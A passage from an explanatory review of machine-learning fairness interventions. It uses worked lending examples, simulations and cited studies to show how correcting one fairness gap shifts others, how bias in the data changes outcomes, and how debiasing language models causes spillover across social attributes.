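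The same decisions close two gaps and widen four when measured against the recorded outcomes. If the records were correct and only 300 people in group B would repay, the last two columns would show the real effect. The spillover would then be mostly harmful, even though the model, decisions and data would be the same.

### A simulation of both kinds of bias

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports a simulation of historical and measurement bias, developed with four researchers from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Each scenario has 100,000 simulated people, split equally into two groups. Each person has some amount of a resource, such as skill or salary, which averages 6 and makes a positive outcome more likely. To create bias, the researchers subtracted between 0 and 9 from one group's resources or from the score that determines its outcomes. They changed the real values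 to simulate historical bias and only the recorded values to simulate measurement bias.

They trained a random forest on two-thirds of the people and tested it on the rest. Without bias, accuracy was 86%, and both groups had a selection rate of 43%, a true positive rate of 82%, a false positive rate of 11%, a precision of 86% and a false omission rate of 14%. They then added bias and compared several interventions, including separate thresholds that enforce demographic parity. For measurement bias in the outcome, they used the true outcomes to calculate the gaps between groups.

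| Bias | Ordinary model | Demographic parity enforced | Protected attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, in a feature | Gaps in every metric | Selection gap closes, but gaps in TPR, precision and false omission rate grow with the bias | No effect |
| Historical, in the outcome | Gaps in every metric | Similar trade-offs | Selection gap closes |
| Measurement, in a feature | Little or no unfairness | Little or no unfairness | Gaps in every metric |
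| Measurement, in the outcome | Gaps grow with the bias | All gaps close | All gaps close |

The third row shows why removing the protected attribute can do harm. If a test understates one group's skills, a model can correct for this when group membership is one of its inputs. Without that input, the model treats the same score as the same level of skill in every group.

The complete repair in the last row depends on the kind of error the researchers introduced, which lowered every score in one group by the same amount, apart from random noise. In a second version, they penalized women with below-median salaries and favored women with above-median salaries. Demographic parity still equalized selection rates but had little effect on the other gaps, because the model had learned to rank the women wrongly and separate thresholds can change only how many women it selects, not how it ranks them.

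*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that historical and measurement bias in the outcome are mathematically equivalent in this kind of model, so a developer cannot tell from the training data which one is present and needs outside evidence. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where such evidence existed, involving a US health-care algorithm that used medical costs to represent medical need. A comparison with patients' actual health showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

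### Other errors in the data

Whether a model trained on mislabeled records meets a fairness constraint on the true outcomes depends on which records are wrong. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied the error in the loan example, where a decision-maker randomly labels some qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified. They proved that a model trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates on these records also satisfies the same constraint on the true outcomes. The same is not true of equal false positive rates or equalized odds.

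The loan example shows why. Demographic parity does not use the outcomes. The good borrowers whose records are correct are a random sample of all good borrowers, so the measured TPR is right. But the recorded defaulters include 200 good borrowers, whom the model tends to approve, and this inflates the measured FPR.

In Baumann's simulation, by contrast, enforcing equal true positive rates did not work when the outcome was mismeasured. This is likely because lowering everyone's score mislabels mainly borderline cases. The people still recorded as positive then have unusually strong features, so their true positive rate overstates the group's actual rate.

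Label errors in both directions can also hurt the group whose records are correct. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reversed 30% of women's income labels in the Adult dataset at random and left men's unchanged. Since only 11% of women have a high income, more than three-quarters of the women recorded as high earners would then be low earners. An accurate model would have a low measured true positive rate for women, and forcing men's and women's measured rates to match can make predictions worse for men.

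Selection bias arises when a dataset is more likely to include some people than others. Favier and colleagues suggest it may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a fraud-detection system relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported non-Dutch residents more often for the same conduct. In Baumann's simulation, randomly removing people from one group had no effect on fairness until very few remained, but keeping mainly group members with few resources created large gaps in selection and true positive rates.

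Favier and colleagues show that selection bias and labeling errors distort a model's estimates differently. If selection depends only on group and outcome, it multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by the same factor for everyone in a group. Reweighing also multiplies each group's odds by a constant, so it can undo this distortion between groups if their true base rates are equal. It cannot exactly undo the labeling errors in the loan example because they change the odds by different factors within a group. They lower a true chance of 90% to 54%, which divides the odds by almost 8, and a true chance of 20% to 12%, which divides them by less than 2.

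### The strength of the correction

A gap pushed past zero is still smaller than before until it has moved by twice its starting size. Small gaps reach this point sooner, so a mild correction can improve several metrics that a stronger one would worsen.

The table shows what happens when the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20% gradually lowers group B's threshold. The 26% row uses an assumed TPR of 71% and FPR of 15%, and the 42% row uses an assumed TPR of 90% and FPR of 30%.

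| Group B's selection rate | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Error-rate gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 26% | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 26 |
| 32% (equalized odds) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 42% | 8 | −10 | −10 | −6 | 37 |
| 50% (demographic parity) | 0 | −15 | −19 | −12 | 42 |

Up to 32%, the first four gaps all shrink. At 42%, the selection and TPR gaps are still smaller than at the start, but the FPR gap is back to its original size and the error-rate gap has grown. Two developers could test the same method on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about the FPR and error-rate gaps because they chose different strengths.

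The precision gap is different because it widens from the first step. A milder correction limits this harm but cannot turn it into a benefit.

### How much is chance

Some differences between studies come from the random division of records into training and test sets. According to Narla, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared fairness interventions on several benchmark datasets and found the results sensitive to this split. *FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce their results directly but found similar variability with default model settings. It also notes that Friedler and colleagues tuned the fairness interventions but not the ordinary models that some of the interventions were applied to. Poorly fitted models may therefore explain part of the variability.

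*FFB* (2023), a benchmark for in-processing methods, attributes differing results in earlier research to inconsistent data preparation and splits, and proposes a standard procedure. This makes methods easier to compare, but results still vary from one random split to another.

Narla ran the law school data through two pipelines, one that kept race as a feature and one that removed it. With gradient boosting, this choice made little difference. The demographic parity constraint cut the selection gap from 35.1 points to 3.0 with race included and from 34.2 to 1.4 without it. Narla also found that otherwise identical runs gave different results until the random seed for the post-processing step was fixed, because that step randomizes some decisions.

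The size of the test set gives a rough idea of how much chance matters. If two groups have true positive rates near r and the test set has n people with positive outcomes in each, the standard error of the TPR gap is:

standard error = √(2r(1 − r)/n)

With a TPR of 80% and 100 actual positives per group, the standard error of the TPR gap is 5.7 points. With 10,000 per group, it is 0.6 points. On a small dataset, an apparent spillover of 5 points may therefore be noise. Testing both models on the same people reduces the noise, because anyone whose decision stays the same doesn't affect the change in the gap. But this does not remove the variation from training on different records. Narla's results also showed that very small groups, or thresholds fitted to the training records, can reverse the apparent effect.

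### When group membership is partly unknown

Many organizations do not know the race or sex of everyone they assess. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested how this missing data affects fairness interventions on four US census tasks: predicting income, employment, public health coverage and whether someone had moved. The study divided the data by year or state in 28 ways and repeated each with five random seeds. It hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels from the interventions but used the complete labels to measure the results.

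Tomar compared an ordinary model with four alternatives. Feature mixing blends records from different states and years that have the same outcome. Protected-group mixing does the same across protected groups. The other two are reweighing and a threshold optimizer that targets equalized odds. The table shows average changes from the ordinary model, in percentage points, so a negative change in a gap is an improvement. The last column gives the share of cases in which overall performance looked acceptable but harm to a subgroup increased.

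| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap by race | Equalized-odds gap by race and sex combined | Precision gap by race | Hidden subgroup harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mixing | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 30.7% |
| Reweighing | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 1.4% |
| Protected-group mixing | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 3.1% |
| Threshold optimizer | −13.3 | −8.2 | −8.7 | +1.6 | 1.0% |

All three methods that use group labels narrowed the equalized-odds gap by race and widened the precision gap. Their 95% confidence intervals for the precision gap exclude zero, although the increases are small. This agrees with the arithmetic for groups with different base rates.

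The effects differ between tasks, which the averages do not show. Protected-group mixing reduced the equalized-odds gap for race and sex combined by 2.0 points when predicting income but increased it by 2.5 points when predicting moves.

The threshold optimizer usually lowered overall accuracy so much that its results would not have looked acceptable, so its 1.0% in the last column does not show that it was safe. Part of that loss arose because it optimizes balanced accuracy, which fell by only 5.7 points. Feature mixing kept overall accuracy high, so harm to subgroups could more easily go unnoticed.

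A second measure shows why such percentages need a baseline. Tomar found that in 69.9% of cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, the results for race and sex combined got worse, through either a wider gap or lower accuracy in the worst-off group. But the same test gave 55.0% when comparing two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. The rate was 94.2% for the threshold optimizer, but it fell to 61.7% among cases where overall accuracy was within one point of the ordinary model's. The confidence interval for that figure, 53.5% to 70.1%, includes the 55.0% baseline.

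Missing labels mattered less than they first seemed to, because hiding them changed the audit's recommended method less often (37.3% of comparisons) than rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new seed did (53.8%). The reruns also drew different records, so the 53.8% includes sampling variation as well as randomness in the methods. With no labels at all, reweighing and protected-group mixing produced exactly the same model as no intervention.

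Tomar measured the results with complete labels, which an organization with missing data would not have. The study therefore shows how missing labels affect the interventions, but not how well an organization could detect spillover among people whose group it does not know.

### What a developer can forecast

Much of the spillover that seems unpredictable can be predicted from the groups' base rates and their final true and false positive rates. The adversarial training experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the Adult dataset is one way to test this. After training, men and women both had a TPR of about 56% and an FPR of about 7%. Combining these rates with the base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women gives the forecasts below.

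| Gap (men minus women, in points) | Before | Forecast | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Error rate | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Precision | 1.7 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| False omission rate | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

Two of the directions were foreseeable before training, although a full forecast needed the final TPR and FPR, which nobody knew until training had finished. Under equalized odds, the selection gap had to shrink unless the TPR exceeded the FPR by more than 86 percentage points. The precision gap had to widen unless false positives almost disappeared.

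For post-processing, a full forecast takes four steps:

1. Calculate each group's base rate and look for outside evidence that the recorded outcomes are correct.
2. Calculate the current gaps with their signs, to see which group each one favors.
3. Use the ROC curves to find each group's TPR and FPR at several strengths of correction.
4. Calculate the remaining gaps, then repeat the calculation for plausible rates of error in the records.

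The last step is to examine how conclusions about a model's fairness change under different assumptions about the errors. Liao and Naghizadeh cite a 2020 framework by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell for this.

For interventions on the data or the training, the third step is only possible after the new model is trained. Every type of intervention also needs testing on new records, preferably over several random splits, with separate results for smaller subgroups. Causal metrics have to be measured separately because they can't be calculated from the confusion matrix alone.

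Testing on more applicants cannot correct for wrong outcome labels. In the loan example, the measured precision gap after the intervention would stay at about 32 points however many applicants the bank added to its records. The bank would need accurate information about who would repay to find that the true gap is zero.

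## Effects on individuals, on other protected attributes and on each group's own outcomes

Two models can have identical gaps between men and women but differ in whether they treat similar applicants alike, whether women gained or men only lost, and how the gap between Black and white applicants changed. A bank therefore cannot determine any of these just by measuring every gap between men and women.

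### Measuring fairness between individuals

The consistency score in AIF360 measures individual fairness, or whether similar people receive similar predictions. It compares each person's decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) with the decisions for the k people whose features are closest, by default five:

consistency = 1 − average of |own decision − share of the k neighbors approved|

If four of an applicant's five neighbors are approved, rejecting the applicant contributes a difference of 0.8 to the average, and approving them contributes 0.2. A score of 1 means everyone gets the same decision as their neighbors.

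A lender that approves everyone also scores 1, whoever deserves a loan. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, raise this objection to the definition by Dwork and colleagues, and add that a fair classifier would remain fair under it if someone reversed all its decisions. They propose measuring inequality in what people receive compared with what they deserve. Each person has a benefit b:

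b = decision − true outcome + 1

A wrongly approved person has a benefit of 2, a correctly classified person 1, and a wrongly rejected person 0. The generalized entropy index, which economists use for income inequality, then summarizes how unequal the benefits are. With n people, an average benefit μ and a constant α, it is:

index = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × sum of [(b/μ)^α − 1]

Speicher and colleagues set α to 2. In their example with ten people, a classifier that wrongly approves two and wrongly rejects two has an index of 0.2, and one that makes three mistakes of each kind has 0.3.

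The index is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the indexes inside each group. The table shows this split for the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%.

| Lender's decisions | Between groups | Within groups | Total | Error rate |
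|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 18% |
| Equalized odds, lower threshold for B | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 20% |
| Equalized odds, randomized decisions | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 23% |
| Demographic parity, lower threshold for B | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 26% |

Both versions of equalized odds close the same two gaps, but randomizing raises the total by more than a third, while lowering B's threshold slightly reduces it. The between-group part starts at zero despite the 30-point selection gap, because each group has as many wrongful approvals as wrongful rejections. It therefore measures a different gap from the ones the lender was trying to close. The index also favors lenders that approve more applicants. Demographic parity raises the error rate by 8 points but leaves the total almost unchanged, because most of the new mistakes are approvals.

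Speicher and colleagues proved that minimizing only the between-group part can increase the within-group part. Their proof compares two classifiers that meet the same accuracy requirement, one with the lowest possible total and one with the lowest possible between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second classifier has a lower between-group part but a total at least as high, so its within-group part must be higher. Because both classifiers are optimal, the proof does not imply that every intervention on an ordinary model makes individuals worse off.

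In one experiment on COMPAS, researchers used a logistic regression model and gradually tightened a constraint meant to equalize false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the between-group part of inequality shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality rose over part of the range, and at some settings it exceeded that of the unconstrained model. Results for individual fairness metrics are also mixed when developers apply several interventions in sequence.

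The between-group part was tiny to begin with. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it peaked at about 0.01 across decision thresholds, while the total peaked at close to 0.6. Closing a group gap can therefore remove only a small share of the inequality that this index measures, most of which comes from individual mistakes. The between-group part is small partly because of the choice of groups. Dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, moves inequality from the within-group part to the between-group part.

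### Whether the two ideals conflict

Suppose an employer adjusts a hiring model to select more women, and a rejected man objects that women with similar qualifications got interviews. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that this disagreement is about why the groups differ, though many papers treat it as a conflict between individual and group fairness.

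The principle "treat like cases alike" can't be applied until someone decides which differences matter. Suppose a college believes that disadvantage outside applicants' control lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could use an individual measure that counts a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, or a group measure such as demographic parity. Under either measure, an applicant with a higher raw score could lose a place. If the college instead believes that the difference reflects personal choices, it could use an individual measure that compares raw scores, or a group measure that requires equal calibration across groups. The individual and group measures conflict only when one is based on the first belief and the other on the second.

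Binns argues that individual fairness measures, like group measures, fail to judge people on their own merits, because a model that gives the same decision to everyone with the same features is still generalizing from other people. This counters a possible defense of individual fairness, that people deserve not to be judged as members of a group.

The argument holds in principle, but the college must still answer a hard factual question, and Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are difficult to establish and open to challenge. A uniform 100-point adjustment would also help group members who faced no disadvantage. Neither belief justifies an intervention that rejects one woman and accepts another when nothing suggests that the original model had ranked them wrongly.

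### Changing places within a group

In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how often fairness methods change people's order within their own group. They trained neural networks on five datasets and compared the scores before and after each intervention using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A tau of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs swapped. The table shows the results for three of the datasets.

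| Method | Adult: women / men | COMPAS: Black / other defendants | Law school: non-white / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Meta-classifier | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.94 | −0.87 / −0.74 |
| Post-processing | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

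On Adult, learned fair representations produced an order unrelated to the original. The disparate impact remover preserves the order of every feature within each group, but it still reordered people because the retrained model combines the features differently. On the law school data, the meta-classifier came so close to reversing the order completely that its scores may have the wrong sign. Retraining an ordinary neural network would also change some people's places, so values slightly below 1 are weak evidence that the fairness method had an effect.

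Post-processing gets a perfect value because it does not change the scores. However, the randomized method for equalized odds reverses decisions without using the scores, so it can reject someone with a very high score and approve someone in the same group with a very low one.

Reordering people within a group makes sense if the bias in the data affects their ranking, as in Baumann's simulation, which penalized only women with below-median salaries. If women instead earn 10% less than equally educated men at every level of education, the data understate all women's prospects by the same proportion but still rank the women correctly. Goethals and colleagues prove that in such cases the best fair decisions need only a different threshold for each group. The proof assumes that the original model uses all the predictive information in the biased data. Real models miss some of it, so a fairness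 method can improve a ranking by accident. On the Adult dataset, adversarial debiasing raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men.

### Equally fair models that affect different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether methods that reach similar accuracy and fairness change the same people's decisions. Of the people whose decisions at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had their decisions changed by every method. This held on all five datasets, and the share was below 2% for demographic parity on a credit dataset.

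Those percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because one method that changes very few decisions limits the overlap across all the methods. On the credit data, reject-option classification changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient changed 18.4%, so the overlap could be at most about 2%, even if everyone affected by the first method was also affected by the second. On Adult, the limit is about 45%, so most of the disagreement there is real.

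The same method can also affect different people each time it runs. The table shows ten runs on Adult, with demographic parity as the target.

| Method | Average share of decisions changed | Share changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
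| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Reject-option classification is stable because it is deterministic. Exponentiated gradient chooses a classifier at random, which probably explains much of its instability, although on COMPAS it changed the decisions for nearly the same people every time. When one of the less stable methods changes the decision about a person, the random seed may be the best explanation available to them.

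### Gains for one group and losses for another

A small gap in selection rates doesn't show how often either group is selected. In the Adult experiment by Goethals and colleagues, learned fair representations left a gap of 0.5 percentage points and selected 0.5% of all people, while reject-option classification left a gap of 5.5 points and selected 39.3%.

Leveling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *Software Fairness Dilemma* cites two studies that found it outside tabular data. Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods in image tasks reduced performance for every group, and most for the privileged one. Maheshwari and colleagues studied image and text tasks with several protected attributes, and found that the best-off group did worse while the worst-off group did not improve.

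*Software Fairness Dilemma* tested eight methods on 44 tabular tasks, made from five datasets and four kinds of model. Thirty-two of the tasks had one protected attribute, which gave 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows how often each group's rates changed significantly over 20 runs.

| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell |
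|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52.0% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 50.8% | 7.4% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 45.7% | 6.6% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

The paper calls this a zero-sum pattern. The counts support the claim that one group gains while the other loses, but not that the gains equal the losses. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by an average of 8.1 points and lowered the privileged group's by 3.5. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.6 points and raised the unprivileged group's by only 0.6. In Zhang and colleagues' adversarial experiment on tabular data, men's true positive rate fell and women's did not rise, which is an example of leveling down.

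Seven of the methods could run on the remaining 12 tasks, which had two protected attributes and therefore four groups. The most privileged group's selection rate fell in 49% of combinations and rose in 18%. The least privileged group's selection rate rose in 68% and fell in 5%. The second most privileged group's selection rate rose about as often as it fell.

Overfitting may explain the contrast with images. Zietlow and colleagues suggested that large image models satisfy the fairness constraint with almost no training error, then perform poorly on new data. The tabular models still had an average training error of 9% after the interventions, and the groups' rates moved in the same directions on training and test data. The contrast may also depend on what counts as a benefit. A group can receive more favorable decisions while the model predicts its members' outcomes less accurately. In lending,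 a higher false positive rate means more loans to people who will default.

To avoid the privileged group's losses, the study also applied MirrorFair, the method it rated best, only to the unprivileged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, this restricted version gave the privileged group a significantly higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the unprivileged group's rate unchanged in 31. Accuracy was about the same, but the gap between the groups' selection rates was significantly wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only one.

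It also raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, which would mean 100 extra loans for a lender with 10,000 applicants. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use this solution, because each extra person it selects from one group takes a place from someone else.

### Protected attributes left out of the intervention

Reducing the gap between men and women can change the gap between races, even when both gaps are measured with the same metric. This is spillover between protected attributes rather than between notions of fairness.

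A fairness intervention that targets one protected attribute can also change disparities in another whenever the two are correlated. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 white applicants, 60% of them women, and 1,000 Black applicants, 30% of them women. If it raises women's approval rates by 15 points and leaves men's unchanged, the overall approval rate rises by 9 points for white applicants but only 4.5 points for Black applicants.

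| | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Approved before | 40% | 60% | 25% | 45% |
| Approved after | 55% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The selection gap between men and women falls from about 15 points to less than one. The gap between white and Black applicants grows from 9 points to 13.5, because a larger share of white applicants are women, who benefit from the change. The increase is 15 points multiplied by the 30-point difference in the share of women. The racial gap would stay the same if women were equally common in both groups, and would shrink if they were more common among Black applicants.

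The overlooked attribute may not be a legally protected one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of caring for children, which is more common among women and reduces pay. A correction based only on sex helps women without children but not men who care for children.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods on five datasets with two protected attributes each. They applied each method to one attribute and measured gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and average odds for the other. Fairness for the ignored attribute decreased in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. Random changes with no real effect would produce a decrease about half the time, so the large and statistically significant decreases are stronger evidence than the 57.5% average.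 These occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average, and in 69.2% for the worst method.

The harm to the ignored attribute, either sex or race, depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that it was no more than 5% for several methods, including MirrorFair, but larger for Fair-SMOTE.

### Language models tuned against gender bias

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, looked for the same kind of spillover in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three language models released in 2023 and 2024. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original model. The pairs came from 3,847 gender questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They then tested the models on other gender questions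 and on the other attributes BBQ covers.

Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. One describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, but gives no relevant information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half give enough information to identify the right person.

With both kinds of question combined, accuracy improved on every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. But it declined on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

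| Accuracy before → after | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Race, ambiguous | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
| Physical appearance, clear | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Mistral and Llama had large declines on the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance, while Qwen had a small one. The published significance tests for Qwen's ambiguous questions include an impossible p-value of 1.611.

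The last two rows suggest that tuning may have made the models more likely to name a person in questions about appearance, rather than more prejudiced. Naming a person is right when the question supplies evidence and wrong when it doesn't. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers that follow a stereotype from wrong answers that contradict one. It also measures something different from the gaps in classifier decisions. Some of the improvement may come from learning the question format, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

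In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) measured stereotypes more directly with StereoSet, which records how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal is 50%. They applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one kind of bias at a time and measuring bias in gender, race, religion and profession. Two of the techniques find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then remove it. A third edits the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

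The techniques sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they often increased other biases or made the model worse at distinguishing sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. The evidence is weakest for religion, which had only 78 test examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points.

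## Combining interventions and constraining several metrics at once

A developer who cares about several fairness metrics has alternatives to targeting one and hoping the rest improve. One is to chain interventions, for example by editing the training data, then training with a fairness constraint, then adjusting the outputs. Another is to constrain every important metric and search for a classifier that keeps all the gaps small.

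### Chaining interventions

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine methods from AIF360 (two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing), both alone and in every chain with at most one method per stage. With an unmodified baseline, this made 60 configurations, 50 of them chains. All used logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit or Bank Marketing. Seven of the nine fairness metrics compare groups, including gaps in false discovery and false omission rates, and two measure individual fairness.

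For each of nine metrics on four datasets, the researchers averaged the results over all configurations with the same number of interventions. One intervention beat two in 16 of the 36 comparisons (44%), and three beat two in exactly half. With so few comparisons, two interventions are barely ahead of one.

The benefit of chaining interventions is clearer under a stricter count. The share of group gaps smaller than one percentage point rose from 2% with no intervention to 12% with three. Among the individual fairness metrics, consistency improved slightly, but the Theil index, which belongs to the same family as the generalized entropy index, got worse.

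Models also predicted less well with longer chains of interventions. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% for privileged groups and from 63% to 49% for unprivileged ones, so the gap in F1 doubled. On the Adult dataset, 13 configurations narrowed the gap in miss rates between men and women, but 10 of them raised the miss rate for at least one sex.

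Chains of interventions took nine of the top ten places for consistency, which Ghai and colleagues count in favor of chaining. But chains made up 50 of the 60 configurations, so a random ranking would give them about eight. Which methods are combined seems to matter more than how many. One three-stage chain ending in reject-option classification appeared in more top-ten lists than any other configuration. Replacing its last step with randomized decisions for equalized odds produced the chain that appeared most often among the worst ten.

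### When one stage undoes another

Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested chains of interventions on COMPAS and on RisCanvi, a dataset of people released from prisons in Catalonia. They repeated each experiment ten times. In two of the chains, the last stage widened a gap that earlier stages had narrowed.

| Data and methods | Selection gap (points) | TPR gap | FPR gap |
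|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, none | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| RisCanvi, reweighing | 4.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| RisCanvi, reweighing, then reject option | 8.6 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| COMPAS, disparate impact remover, then adversarial training | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| COMPAS, the same two, then equalized odds | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On RisCanvi, reject-option classification left all three gaps larger than with no intervention, but this was not typical. Across both datasets, adding a post-processing step to an earlier intervention narrowed the selection gap in 23 of the 32 comparisons possible from the published results and widened it in 7.

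Equalized odds leaves a selection gap equal to the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which explains the COMPAS case. The base rates there are about 12 points apart, and an accuracy of 66% implies that TPR exceeds FPR by roughly 32 points, so the selection gap should be about 4 points. The last stage largely determined the gap in the nine COMPAS configurations that ended with equalized odds. Their gaps ranged from 0.9 to 28.4 points before that stage and from 3.2 to 4.0 points after it.

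Adding reweighing to the front of three chains changed none of the published figures on either dataset, so some chains may have included stages that had no effect. The study did not measure precision or false omission rates, so its results do not establish whether chaining protects sufficiency.

In Irish health data, an early-stage intervention undid fairness gains. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues used records of 376,357 members of a healthcare organisation to predict who would give negative feedback. They divided members by race, gender and age, and compared nine groups with white men aged 65 or over. The table shows the ratio of selection rates, where 1 is parity.

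| Methods | Asian men aged 65+ | Range across the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33–0.99 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.40 | 0.40–1.00 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.99 | 0.99–1.17 |
| Equalized odds | 0.34 | 0.34–1.00 |
| Remover, then exponentiated gradient | 0.79 | 0.79–0.98 |
| Exponentiated gradient, then equalized odds | 0.99 | 0.98–1.15 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78–1.00 |

Running the disparate impact remover before exponentiated gradient moved the ratio further from parity in six of the nine groups. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that multi-stage interventions outperform single-stage ones, but exponentiated gradient alone did almost as well on this metric as the best chain. The comparison is imperfect because they tested the chains ending in equalized odds on a separate tenth of the data.

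### From impossibility to feasibility

Chaining does not tell the methods which combination of gaps the developer wants. Constraints do, by setting a tolerance for each one:

|gap in metric k| ≤ tolerance for metric k

The impossibility theorems apply when every tolerance is zero. With larger tolerances, the constraints are compatible if some pair of true and false positive rates in each group satisfies them all.

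Boubekraoui and colleagues define a constraint called combined parity, which imposes demographic parity and equalized odds together during training. The bound by Matsui Smola and Smola can be applied to the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%. If selection rate, TPR and FPR may each differ between the groups by up to 5 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most (5 + 5)/30, or 33 points, compared with 60 points in group A now. Allowing gaps of 10 points raises the limit to 67, so the lender could keep its decisions as informative as they are now, if its scores allow that combination of rates.

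Bell and colleagues calculate the size of what they call the fairness region, the set of error rates that meet all the tolerances. Their formula covers the gaps in miss rate, false positive rate and overall error rate. With the same tolerance γ for all three and a base-rate gap d, the region's share of all possible pairs of miss rate and false positive rate is:

share = 4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

The formula follows from the error-rate gap under equalized odds, d × (miss rate − FPR). The tolerances allow a gap of at most 2γ, so the miss rate and FPR must be within 2γ/d of each other. When γ is at least half of d, every pair of miss rate and FPR qualifies. With base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, 75% of pairs qualify. That percentage overstates a developer's options because it includes classifiers that do worse than chance and others that no available model could match.

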